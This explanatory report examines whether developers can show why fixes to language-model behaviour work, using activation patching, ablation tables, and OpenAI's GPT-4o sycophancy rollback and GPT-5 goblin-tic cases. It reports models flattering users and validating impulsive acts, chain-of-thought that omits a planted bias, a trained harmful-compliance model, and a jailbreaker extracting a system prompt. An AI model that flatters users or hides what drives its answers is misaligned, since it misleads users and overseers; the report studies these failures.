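# Can developers truthfully explain why a fix to a neural network's behavior works?

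## What a developer claims when explaining a fix

A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on a very large set of numbers. Training sets these numbers automatically, so when a language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, does something its developer does not want, such as praising poor work, there is no faulty line of code to correct. Developers instead retrain the model, shift its internal activity in a chosen direction while it runs, filter its training data or outputs, or restore an older version. A *fix* is any such change made deliberately to reduce an unwanted behavior.

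Developers usually also say why a fix worked, and the question is how far anyone can show that such an explanation is true. A wrong explanation matters even when the fix works, because people use it to guess where the fix will fail and to decide what to do next time.

Scurvy, which killed sailors on long voyages, is an old example from medicine. James Lind showed in the mid-eighteenth century that lemons cured it. Boge and Mosig (2024), in *Causality and scientific explanation of artificial intelligence systems in biomedicine*, recount how the remedy stayed in dispute for more than a century after its adoption, because nobody could explain why the juice stopped working after boiling or contact with copper, or why limes worked less well than lemons. Many people in the nineteenth century believed that the fruit's acid was the cure, which implied that the more acidic lime was better. The Royal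 Navy switched to West Indian limes, which contain much less vitamin C. An animal experiment in 1918 found that the navy's lime juice had almost no power against scurvy. The acid theory did no harm until people used it to choose a substitute for lemon juice.

Batch normalization, a machine learning technique introduced in 2015, makes training much faster by rescaling the signals entering each layer of a network. Its inventors said it worked because it kept those signals stable while the earlier layers changed. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) tested this explanation in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* After the rescaling step, they added random noise whose average and spread kept changing, which made the signals less stable than in a network without batch normalization. Training still went almost as well as with the ordinary technique. They proposed instead that batch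 normalization smooths the training problem, so that a step in a promising direction stays promising for longer. They also found that other rescaling methods, which leave the signals less stable, helped about as much. A developer who believed the first explanation would have had no reason to try those methods.

Nobody in this debate doubted that batch normalization works, but Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, point out that its inventors presented a speculation about why it works as technical fact. The inventors did not define the key quantity precisely enough to measure, and later papers repeated the explanation as well known. The smoothing view that replaced it is not entirely settled either. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) calls the two views complementary and the smoothing view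 more directly testable, while Dannemann and Junike (2025), in *Batch normalization does not improve initialization*, give a counterexample to a subsidiary claim that they attribute to the 2018 work on smoothing.

### Four claims in one sentence

Suppose a developer says, "Our new training examples taught the model to be candid, so it no longer flatters people." This statement combines several claims that need different evidence.

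- The *effect claim*: a measured behavior became rarer after the fix.
- The *cause claim*: a particular change, and not something else altered at the same time, produced the drop.
- The *mechanism claim*: a particular change inside the model carried the effect.
- The *scope claim*: the improvement will hold in situations that nobody tested.

Running the same test before and after the fix is enough for the effect claim. But a drop between two measurements can have many causes. Jones, Trofimov and colleagues (2026), in *Can Evidential Pluralism mitigate bias and motivated reasoning?*, list explanations other than causation for why two things go together, including confounding (a further factor that influences both), biased selection, chance and trends over time. *Why do ineffective treatments seem helpful?* (2009) adds regression to the mean, the tendency of an extreme measurement to be followed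 by a more ordinary one. Regression to the mean can mislead developers too. Language models answer with some randomness, so if a developer collects the prompts on which a model behaved worst on Monday and tries them again on Tuesday, the model will probably do better even if it hasn't changed.

A more common difficulty is that developers change several things at once. Lipton and Steinhardt describe researchers who propose many modifications without testing what happens when each one is removed, although sometimes a single one produces the whole improvement. In one of their examples, gains that researchers had credited to new network designs came from better tuning of the training settings.

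Showing that a fix caused an improvement doesn't show how it did so. Randomized trials support lithium as a treatment for bipolar disorder, but Boge and Mosig note that its mechanism of action remains unknown. Knowing what a remedy acts on also doesn't establish what was wrong in the first place. *Is the serotonin hypothesis/theory of depression still relevant?* (2023) argues that antidepressants can work through serotonin whether or not a serotonin disorder causes depression. Similarly, strengthening some "candor" signal inside a model may suppress flattery even if a weak candor signal didn't cause the flattery.

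As for scope, *Protocol* (2025), a plan for a review of evidence on face masks, describes the first modern randomized trial, which tested streptomycin against tuberculosis. The statistician Austin Bradford Hill got a positive result but did not treat the drug's effectiveness as established, because bacteria were known to develop resistance. Neural networks can surprise developers in a similar way, since training on narrow material sometimes changes behavior far outside it. In emergent misalignment, for example, training on a narrow set of bad examples can lead to broadly harmful behavior.

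Philosophers of medicine disagree about whether a causal claim needs a mechanism. Jones and colleagues argue that it needs both a suitable correlation and a mechanism that can account for the correlation. Their opponents reply that accounts of mechanisms are a notorious source of error, and Jones and colleagues themselves quote the philosopher Miriam Solomon on how such accounts give an "illusion of a complete, often linear, narrative". For neural networks, the opponents seem to be right about the cause claim. A developer can train the same model again with one ingredient left out, which no doctor can do with a patient, and such a clean comparison can support a cause claim even when the mechanism is unknown. But knowledge of the mechanism is hard to replace when supporting the scope claim. Bradford Hill's doubts, for example, came from knowledge of bacteria that the trial result did not contain.

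### Truthful statements and faithful explanations

Developers are truthful when they say what they believe and how uncertain they are. An explanation is *faithful* if it names the causes in the model that produced the effect and roughly how much each contributed. An explanation can have either property without the other. The naval surgeon who credited the acid was sincere but named the wrong cause. A developer who confidently names a cause without testing it may be right, but has still misreported how strong the evidence is.

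The word "faithful" comes from research on explaining individual model outputs. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) contrast it with "plausible", meaning convincing to people. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind when somebody will act on it. They also treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, which suits fixes because a fix seldom works for a single reason.

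*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a check on an explanation must be capable of refuting it. Some methods for explaining a network fail this standard because they give the same output after a researcher has replaced the network's weights with random numbers. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes testing whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. By the same test, a faithful explanation of a fix should help an outsider predict where the fix will fail. Asking the model itself is unreliable. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) builds on experiments in which researchers planted a bias and showed that it drove a model's answer, yet the model's written reasoning did not mention it. No direct measure of faithfulness exists, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*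 (2026) describes how the available substitutes rest on different assumptions and can give different results. The remaining way to check an explanation is to run experiments on the model and its training.

### What there is inside a model to name

A network's *weights* are the numbers that training adjusts. They stay the same from one conversation to the next. *Activations* are the numbers that the network computes from its weights and the text it is given, and they change with every word. A *neuron* is a single unit in a layer, with one activation. In most language models, the layers pass information along through the *residual stream*, a list of numbers for each position in the text. Every layer reads this list and adds to the numbers in it. In this report, *h* is the list at one layer and one position. It may contain thousands of numbers, and it helps to think of it as a point that can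 move in different directions in a space with thousands of dimensions.

Most retraining takes one of two forms. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the developer supplies examples of good answers, and training adjusts the weights to make such answers more likely. In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces its own answers, a *reward signal* scores them, and training makes the kinds of answers that score highly more likely. The score may come from human ratings, from a second network trained to imitate human ratings, or from both, so the developer may not know exactly what raises it.

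Researchers commonly read activations in two ways. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of the numbers in *h* to predict some property, such as whether the answer will contain flattery. Reading neurons one at a time is less useful because, as *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) explains, one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network designed to avoid this problem. It is trained to rebuild *h* by adding together a small number of directions from a large learned dictionary, and many of these directions, called *features*, respond to one recognizable kind of content. However, the dictionary is not unique. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, cite an experiment in which about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same model. A developer who reports that "the flattery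 feature" became inactive is therefore describing one possible way of dividing up the activity.

Other tools change the activations. *Activation steering* adds a chosen direction while the model runs:

h' = h + αv

Here *v* is the direction, often the average difference between the model's activations on two kinds of text, such as flattering and candid answers, and α sets how strongly to push the activations along it. A negative α pushes them the opposite way. *Ablation* means removing something to see what changes. Ablating part of a model usually means setting some activations to zero or to their average value, while ablating an ingredient of a training procedure means training again without it.

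*Activation patching* copies activations from one run into another. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe a standard version with three runs. The researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves its activations, runs it on "The Colosseum is in", then repeats the second run with one component's activations replaced by the saved ones. If the model now answers "Paris", that component matters for the answer. To study a fix, researchers use the same text for both runs and copy activations between two models. *Weight Patching* (2026) describes this variant, and *Alignment is Localized* (2025) used it to swap activations one layer at a time between versions of a model from before and after training on human preferences.

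Each kind of evidence supports a narrower claim than it first appears to. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use the example of refusal, a model's declining to answer a harmful request. If a probe predicts refusals from a layer, a developer can say that refusal is readable there, but this doesn't show that the layer computes it. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, the developer can say that the intervention works under the tested conditions, but the evidence doesn't establish that it is *the* refusal mechanism or that it will survive new attempts to trick the model. Joshi and colleagues add a third and harder question, whether a given change would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that it actually complied with.

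### An invented case: flattery falls from 20% to 5%

Suppose an assistant is tested on 1,000 prompts in which a user shares mediocre work and asks for an opinion, and it flatters the user on 20% of them. In a single release, the developer fine-tunes the assistant on examples of candid feedback and adds a reward signal that deducts points for unearned praise. Flattery falls to 5%. The margin of error on this 15-point drop is about 3 points either way, so the developer can safely claim that the release reduced flattery on prompts like these. The developer attributes the drop to the candid examples.

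To test that claim about the cause, the developer trains two more models, each with only one of the changes, and gives all four models the same test.

| | Old reward signal | New reward signal |
|---|---|---|
| Without candid examples | 20% | 7% |
| With candid examples | 18% | 5% |

The developer was sincere in the announcement but mistakenly credited the examples. The new reward signal removes 13 points with or without them. The examples remove 2 points, which is within the margin of error, so they may have had no effect. Two training runs with the same setup can also differ by a point or two, so a careful developer would train several models for each combination of changes.

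Two changes have an *interaction* when the effect of one depends on whether the other is present. Its size is the rate with both changes, minus the two rates with one change each, plus the rate with neither. In the table above, that is 5 − 18 − 7 + 20 = 0, so the changes don't interact. If the single-change models had instead scored 19% and 18%, the interaction would be 5 − 19 − 18 + 20 = −12 points. Each change would do almost nothing alone, both would be *necessary* for most of the drop, and there would be no sensible way to divide the credit between them. If both single-change models had scored 6%, either change would be *sufficient* for nearly the whole drop. A developer who tested only the removal of the candid examples would then see flattery rise from 5% to 6% and conclude that the examples were useless, although on their own they would reduce it by 14 points.

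A table of this kind separates the effects of the two listed changes, but does not account for a third. Suppose the developer also replaced the program that grades answers for flattery with a more lenient one, and the 20% figure came from the old grader. Any comparison with that figure would confound the new grader's leniency with the effect of training. The developer can correct this by grading the original model's answers again with the new grader. The table also cannot trace the effect to individual training examples. Researchers use other methods for that, such as influence functions.

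Next the developer makes a mechanism claim: the fix works by turning down a "praise" direction inside the model. A probe finds that activity along this direction is high when the old model flatters and lower in the fixed one. So far this is only a correlation. To test it, the developer runs the old model on the 1,000 prompts and overwrites its activity along the praise direction with the fixed model's activity on the same prompt. Flattery falls from 20% to 17%. The share of the effect recovered is

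(20 − 17) / (20 − 5) = 3/15 = 20%.

Zhang and Nanda scale their patching results this way, with 0 meaning no change and 1 meaning full recovery. By this test, the praise direction alone produces a fifth of the improvement, so it is part of the explanation but unlikely to be the whole explanation.

In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), copying a fine-tuned model's activity within an interpretable subspace into the original model raised accuracy only from 36.3% to 37.3%. Copying it along a small set of directions taken from the difference between the two models raised accuracy to 73.0%. Most of the gain therefore came through directions that had no ready-made description, and almost none came through the interpretable subspace.

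The reverse patch tests whether the change along this direction is necessary. Suppose the developer copies the old model's praise activity into the fixed model, and flattery rises from 5% to 14%. Removing the change raises flattery by 9 points, although adding it alone to the old model lowered flattery by just 3. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use simple logical circuits to explain why neither result implies the other. If an output needs both A and B, restoring A alone achieves nothing, while disrupting A alone breaks the behavior. If either A or B is enough, restoring A works, but disrupting A has no visible effect because B still produces the output. Real models contain similar backups, components that are normally idle and take over when another is disrupted. In one study they cite, the backup compensated for about 70% of the loss, so an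 ablation can make an important component look minor.

A patched model is also an artificial hybrid of two models, and it may behave like neither. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports one case in which copying activity from a fine-tuned model into the original lowered the original's score to −0.48, past the fine-tuned model's own score of −0.04. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) uses a sensible control for this. It copied activity between differently trained models to test whether a carried digit in arithmetic would transfer with it, and compared every effect with that of a transfer on the same problem, where only mixing the models could cause a change. With this control, the hypothesized effect failed the checks that the researchers had set in advance.

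Even a large, well-controlled patching effect may mislead developers about where the effect lies. A patch can act through a parallel pathway that is normally dormant, so the output changes as predicted but for a reason unconnected with how the model usually works. Lin and Liu say that patching tacitly assumes this doesn't happen, and they argue more generally that a good score on a validation test does not identify a cause. They audited ten interpretability papers and found that none had a section stating the assumptions behind its causal claims, and that eight used a validation score as a full or partial substitute for stating them. They chose the papers by hand, so these counts don't estimate how common the problem is in the field, but their conceptual argument doesn't depend on the counts.

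The share of an effect that a patch recovers also depends on the unit of measurement. Heimersheim and Nanda observe that the same change to a model's internal score for an answer can move the answer's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. In the flattery example, the patch recovers 20% of the effect measured in percentage points, but about 13% measured in log-odds (the logarithm of how often the model flatters divided by how often it does not). Both figures are correct, so a developer who quotes one should name the unit.

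All these tests used the same 1,000 prompts about mediocre work. Heimersheim and Nanda state that patching results cover only the prompts in the experiment. The developer would have to test separately whether the assistant still flatters a user who describes a reckless investment, or who has argued with it for an hour, because any claim about those conversations is a scope claim.

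## OpenAI's accounts of flattery in GPT-4o and goblins in GPT-5 models

OpenAI has published detailed explanations of two unwanted behaviors in its language models. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, caused it to flatter users. A year later, the company described how several models in its GPT-5 series had started mentioning goblins and gremlins unprompted. OpenAI ended the flattery within days by restoring an older model, before it knew the cause. It spent months looking for the source of the goblin mentions, but then changed several things at once.

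### The GPT-4o update and its reversal

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing an update to GPT-4o on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. Staff monitored user feedback and internal signals over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. The model had become *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried to please people at the expense of candor. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the *system prompt*, the instructions that a model receives before a conversation begins. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, a *rollback* that took about 24 hours.

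The update generally did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared questions before release. It also did well in A/B tests, in which a small number of users try the new version and the developer compares their ratings, preferences and usage with other people's. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI required for a release tracked sycophancy. OpenAI released the update on the strength of the good test results and later called this the wrong decision.

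OpenAI should have given the A/B result little weight because people tend to like flattery. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments with 2,405 participants in which validating advice made people less willing to accept responsibility or repair a conflict, but they preferred and trusted the validating assistants more. OpenAI had also trained the update with an added reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The A/B tests used the same kind of rating, so if users rated flattery highly during training, they would do so in the tests too.

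OpenAI did not publish the wording of its emergency system prompt. *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025) reports versions that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted from the model. The earlier one told the model to "match the user's vibe", and the later one told it to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". If these versions are accurate, the old instructions may have contributed to the flattery. The change of prompt also complicates the before-and-after comparison, because users who found ChatGPT more candid on Tuesday were talking to an older model with new instructions. To separate the effects of the model and the prompt, OpenAI would have to test both models under both prompts. It gives no measurement from the hours when the flattering model was running with the new prompt.

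Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Goldman that a prompt might be a poor remedy because telling a model not to be sycophantic may only teach it to avoid flattery that people would notice. His warning concerns the scope claim, since a patched model could do well on obvious cases and still flatter people in subtler ways.

### Why a rollback can work without a diagnosis

A rollback restores an earlier set of the model's weights, so it undoes everything the update changed, including changes whose effects nobody understands. If the problem appeared with the update and disappears after the rollback, the developer can reasonably say that something in the update caused it, without explaining what any individual change did.

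The restored version had also been in ordinary use, so its flaws were familiar. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode. A new patch might have had side effects that nobody had seen.

However, a rollback can only return a behavior to its earlier level. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, Adler questioned whether the problem had gone away and what tests for sycophancy would have shown if OpenAI had run any. OpenAI described the restored model as more balanced but published no sycophancy rate for either version, so nobody outside the company can say how large the improvement was or how much flattery remained. The claim that the rollback reduced flattery is still believable, because users complained loudly about the update and the restored model came from before it.

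The rollback also removed improvements that OpenAI wanted to keep. To bring those back safely, the company needed to know which of them had caused the flattery.

### From short-term feedback to a combination of changes

In its first explanation, OpenAI said its main error was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It therefore planned to revise how it used feedback so that long-term user satisfaction counted heavily.

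OpenAI gave a more complicated account on May 2. The update had included several changes, including to how the model used feedback, memory (information from a person's earlier conversations) and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". User ratings had probably made the shift larger because they sometimes favor agreeable answers.

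OpenAI hedged nearly every step of this explanation. It called the explanation an "early assessment" and wrote that each change "may have played a part". It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. These qualifications make the account more truthful than the first one but no more likely to be faithful, because OpenAI reported no experiment that tested either explanation.

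Changes that look harmless individually could combine in this way. Suppose the primary reward signal scores a candid answer 10 points above a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the comparison 4 points toward flattery. The candid answer still wins by 6 points with any one change and by 2 with any two. With all three, the flattering answer wins by 2, so training starts to favor flattery even though each change passed its own test. Removing any one of the three would make the candid answer score higher again, so three engineers who each removed a different change could each conclude that they had found the cause.

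This calculation treats every change as part of the reward. The thumbs ratings were a reward signal, but memory and fresher data are not obviously reward signals. The second account is least developed here, because OpenAI does not explain how those two changes would have weakened a reward signal.

Both explanations could be true, since short-term feedback could have been the largest of several causes, but they imply different fixes. If the first is right, the developer should look for a better kind of user feedback. If the second is right, adding a signal for long-term satisfaction might further weaken the primary reward's influence, and the developer should check that this influence is still strong enough each time a signal is added. As with the acid theory of scurvy, choosing the wrong explanation does harm only when somebody acts on it.

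OpenAI could distinguish between these explanations by training a version with the thumbs signal as the only change and measuring how often it flatters. If it flatters nearly as much as the withdrawn model, the feedback was sufficient and the first explanation is close to the truth. If it flatters little more than the old model, the other changes mattered too. Testing every combination of the three changes would take eight models. OpenAI already had the versions with none and all of the changes, so it would need six more, or more than six if the unnamed changes also mattered. OpenAI says that it usually tests adjustments independently before combining them, so if it kept the single-change versions, it could have tested them for sycophancy without any new training.

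Willison (2025), in the commentary *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, compared OpenAI's second post favorably to a good outage postmortem, the report engineers write after a service fails. Like a postmortem, the post gives a timeline and frankly describes a bad decision. But engineers investigating an outage can often reproduce the failure and undo one change at a time, and OpenAI's post describes no equivalent step for GPT-4o.

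### Following the goblins to a reward signal

OpenAI investigated the goblin problem more thoroughly than the flattery. According to its report *Where the goblins came from* (2026), users complained in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, that the model was oddly overfamiliar. Staff began checking for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had run into a few goblins and gremlins asked them to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI doesn't report how common either word was, but it did not find the level alarming at the time.

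The increase was larger with GPT-5.4. A second analysis found the words concentrated in responses to people who had selected "Nerdy", one of the personalities that ChatGPT offered. In the system prompt for Nerdy, OpenAI asked for an enthusiastic, playful mentor who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". The other responses were 39 times as numerous but contained half as many mentions, so an average Nerdy response had 78 times as many as an average response without the personality.

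OpenAI suspected that training had amplified the habit. It used Codex, its coding agent, to examine answers that the model had produced during reinforcement learning. For each task, Codex compared how the reward signals had scored answers with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". The signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, giving higher scores to the answers with creatures in 76.2% of the audited datasets. This percentage doesn't measure how much higher the scores were.

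OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, so the reward did not by itself explain why goblins appeared elsewhere. OpenAI tracked how often the words appeared during training, with and without the prompt. As mentions rose with the prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it. The company concluded that the evidence "suggests" the habit had spread from Nerdy training to the model's general behavior.

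OpenAI also proposed a feedback loop. Training rewards a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers mention creatures. The model then mentions creatures more often in its practice answers. Developers use some of those answers for supervised fine-tuning, which strengthens the habit further. When staff searched the fine-tuning data for the next model, GPT-5.5, they found many examples with goblins and gremlins, and identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as other tics.

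OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. For later training, it removed the reward signal that favored goblins and filtered out examples containing creature words. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found what it considers the root cause, and employees noticed the habit of mentioning goblins as soon as they tested the model in Codex. To suppress it, they added a line to the *developer prompt*, a set of standing instructions much like a system prompt.

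### How well the evidence supports the goblin account

OpenAI has much better evidence for its account of goblins in GPT-5 models than it had for its account of flattery in GPT-4o. The investigators looked at training records, found a specific signal and followed the behavior over time. But some of their findings support a narrower conclusion than the one they drew.

One weakness of the reward audit is that OpenAI didn't report the number of datasets. Even if the Nerdy signal didn't favor creature answers, they would come out ahead in about half the datasets by chance. The smallest number of datasets that gives 76.2% is 21, with creature answers ahead in 16. If the datasets were independent, a result at least that lopsided would occur by chance about 1.3% of the time. That is fairly strong evidence if the signal was chosen in advance. It would be weaker if Codex had searched through, say,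 20 signals for the most suspicious one, because the chance of at least one looking this lopsided by luck would be over 20%. But luck is probably not the explanation, because the concentration of goblins in Nerdy responses had already given OpenAI a reason to suspect this signal.

Answers with goblins in them are probably more playful in other ways too, so the Nerdy reward may have favored them for their jokes and metaphors rather than for the goblins. OpenAI's post supports both readings. Its opening summary says that the company gave "particularly high rewards for metaphors with creatures", but its description of the feedback loop starts with rewards for a playful style in general. Somebody could easily test this by replacing each goblin in the rewarded answers with an equally fitting metaphor that has no creature in it, then scoring the answers again. Lower scores would show that the reward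 favored the creatures themselves. If the scores stayed the same, removing creatures from the data would leave the real preference in place, and the next model might develop a different tic.

The parallel rise also does not establish that the habit spread from Nerdy training. Suppose mentions rise from 1% to 4% of answers with the Nerdy prompt, and from 0.1% to 0.4% without it. Transfer from Nerdy training could produce this pattern, but so could anything else in training that made goblins four times as likely everywhere, such as a second reward signal or a batch of reused answers. The ratio between the two rates stays at ten throughout. So if OpenAI's two rates grew in proportion, the training it tracked did not create the ratio between them. Most of the 78-fold concentration would then have come from the wording of the Nerdy prompt, from earlier rounds of training, or from the kinds of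 conversation that Nerdy users have. The concentration that led OpenAI to the Nerdy reward may therefore be due more to the prompt than to the reward.

Experiments on smaller models make the transfer plausible. To study the goblin case, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, fine-tuned open models on answers that always included the word "Goblin". They used a different system prompt for each model, then tested every model under all the prompts. The habit spread widely from some prompts, such as "You are a helpful assistant", and little from others. Across 120 models and four habits, the habits tended to spread less when the training prompt put the model in an internal state far from its default one. The correlation was 0.72 in one model family and 0.59 in the other.

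A habit learned under one personality can therefore spread beyond it, but does not always. These models learned by imitating examples, whereas the Nerdy training used rewards, so the results cannot show how far goblins would have spread at OpenAI. They do suggest that the spread depends on earlier training. When Zhao and colleagues taught a model the goblin habit first without a system prompt and then under a particular one, the gap between that prompt and the others shrank from 63.5 percentage points to 4.8. Much of this is unsurprising, because the first stage alone would have produced goblins under every prompt. But earlier training on one habit also made different habits spread more widely when they were taught later. OpenAI's models go through many stages of training, and the company does not say which ones came before the Nerdy reward.

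How far a habit appears to have spread also depends on the unit of measurement. Zhao and colleagues measure spread as a difference in percentage points, so a habit 78 times as common under one prompt as elsewhere could look tightly confined. OpenAI compared relative increases, and by that measure the same habit spread almost completely.

OpenAI did not claim to have identified a mechanism inside the model, unlike researchers who have edited individual neurons to reduce sycophancy. Zhao and colleagues show how it could support such a claim. They used activation patching to copy the original model's activity into the fine-tuned one, either at the positions of the system prompt or at the few positions that mark the start of every answer. Patching the system prompt greatly reduced goblins when they had remained limited to the prompt used in training. In the model trained as a "helpful assistant",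 where goblins had spread to other prompts, patching the start-of-answer positions had a larger effect than patching the system prompt. A similar experiment on a GPT-5 model could test whether goblins with and without the Nerdy prompt depend on the same internal activity.

### What the fixes reveal, and the missing training run

Retiring the Nerdy personality was a product fix that changed the instructions at the start of some users' conversations but not the model's weights. OpenAI attributes a drop in GPT-5.4's mentions of goblins to this change. If former Nerdy users then saw goblins only as often as everybody else, total mentions would have fallen by about two thirds. A drop that large would show that the prompt had been necessary for many of the mentions. It would also be evidence against the idea that Nerdy users simply talked about goblins more, because they would have kept doing so.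 But it could not show whether the prompt produced goblins through its wording or through the training attached to it, because retiring the personality hid both effects at once.

GPT-5.5 is more informative because it never had a Nerdy personality after release, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even when OpenAI excluded Nerdy responses from the comparison. So the habit did not require the Nerdy prompt and must have come from training. This fits OpenAI's account well, but it also fits any other account that traces the habit to training, because GPT-5.5 differed from its predecessor in many ways besides its exposure to goblins.

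OpenAI removed the reward signal and the creature examples together for later models, and its post contains no results from a model trained after that. Even if the next model had never mentioned goblins, nobody could tell which change was responsible. The table shows what would happen without the Nerdy prompt in two extreme cases, one where the reward acts directly on the new model and one where reused examples pass the habit from model to model.

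| Nerdy reward | Creature examples | If the reward acts directly | If reused examples carry the habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | Goblins | Goblins |
| Removed | Kept | Few goblins | Goblins |
| Kept | Filtered out | Goblins | Few goblins |
| Removed | Filtered out | Few goblins | Few goblins |

The first row is roughly what happened with GPT-5.5, and the last is what OpenAI did next. The two cases would produce the same result in each of those rows, so only the middle two rows can distinguish them. It may also be that each route contributed part of the habit.

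Even the middle rows leave the origin of the goblins uncertain, because the reused examples came from earlier models that may have picked up goblins from the Nerdy reward. If GPT-5.5 kept its goblins when trained without the reward, the reward could still have started the spread a generation earlier. To settle this, OpenAI would have to take a version of the model from before any Nerdy training and repeat the later stages without the Nerdy reward. It should keep everything else the same, including the Nerdy prompts, and take any answers reused for fine-tuning from the new run. If goblins outside the Nerdy prompt no longer became more common, the reward was necessary for the spread. If they increased as much as before, OpenAI's account would be wrong about the main cause. OpenAI could use a smaller increase to estimate the reward's share.

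Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, carried out an experiment of this kind on small models. A model wrote lists of invented words or numbers, and a second model that had been made to prefer one animal scored them. The first model never saw the animal's name, yet in many of the set-ups its own preferences moved slightly toward that animal, compared with a run whose judge preferred another. To find out what carried the effect, Kim and Choi split the reward into a part that the two judges shared, *c*, and a part that reflected the difference between them, *s*. They then trained on

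r = c + αs

with the strength α under their control. Setting α to zero removed only the difference between the judges, and the transfer disappeared. The shared part was between ten and a hundred times larger than the part that carried the preference, so a small component of a reward can have an effect of its own. For the goblin case, *s* would be the Nerdy signal, and running several values of α would show whether goblins increase with its strength.

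Repeating part of a very large model's training several times is expensive, so OpenAI could start with a small model and a shortened version of the procedure. A positive result would show that the proposed loop can work on its own, though it would not prove what happened in GPT-5.4.

The developer prompt is the one fix that outsiders can test. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the lines mentioning goblins, so anyone could run the same tasks on the same GPT-5.5 weights with and without those lines and count the mentions of creatures. This comparison could give clear evidence of the instruction's effect. It would not show that the model had lost the habit, since an instruction can suppress a trained habit without removing it. Zhao and colleagues trained a small model to accept harmful requests. It accepted none before that training, all of them afterward without a system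 prompt, and 26.2% when a safety prompt told it to refuse.

Counting mentions of creatures also misses anything else the Nerdy reward may have taught. Bogdanovici, in *How an RL glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture*, argues that OpenAI noticed goblins because the word is funny and easy to search for, while recurring sentence structures or a conversational rhythm could spread unnoticed. This objection is fair, but so far it describes only a possibility. Word counts can also overstate a habit by including legitimate uses. Wu and colleagues define a verbal tic as an expression with only a weak connection to what the conversation needs, and OpenAI's search found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. In October 2026, Wu and colleagues found few comparable measurements of such habits in the newest models, so outsiders have little to check OpenAI's fix against.

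News coverage made OpenAI's account sound more certain than it was. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reported that OpenAI had found a single reward mechanism responsible for the Nerdy personality's frequent mentions of creatures. OpenAI had written that this reward was one of many small incentives that shape a model's behavior. Its evidence suggests that the reward probably contributed, but doesn't show how much of the behavior would have appeared without it.

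### Root causes under the EU code

OpenAI chose to publish both accounts. In the European Union, developers of the most advanced models can also commit to explaining certain failures to regulators by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets out what the code's signatories report after a serious incident. The goblins would not have counted as a serious incident, and the flattery would have counted only if it had led to a harm the chapter lists, such as serious harm to a person's mental health.

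A developer must file a first report within two to fifteen days of learning that its model was involved in an incident, depending on the harm. This report covers the chain of events and the developer's response but need not contain a root cause analysis, which is due in the final report, no later than 60 days after the developer resolves the incident. The analysis describes the outputs that led to the incident and the factors that contributed to them, "including the inputs used and any failures or circumventions of systemic risk mitigations". Reward signals and training data could count as contributing factors, although this passage does not mention them.

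Signatories provide all this "to the best of their knowledge" and record any information that is missing. The European Commission's text suggests controlling for confounding variables and repeating tests under varied conditions when testing a model's risks. It sets no comparable standard for root cause analyses and does not call for retraining a model without the suspected ingredient. An incident can count as resolved once the developer has taken corrective measures to repair the harm where possible and to assess and reduce the related risks. The developer does not need to have established the cause, so a rollback like OpenAI's could start the 60-day period while the explanation was still an early assessment.

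## Filters on training data and on outputs

OpenAI filtered creature words out of its training data at the same time as it removed a reward signal, so nobody could tell which change mattered. An *output filter* can be much easier to test. It is a separate program that checks a model's conversations as they happen and blocks some of the answers. It leaves the weights unchanged, so a developer can give the model the same prompts with the filter on and off, and attribute any consistent difference to the filter. A *data filter* removes documents before training, which produces a different model. To learn what the missing documents would have done, the developer has to train another model on data that includes them.

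### One model under two names

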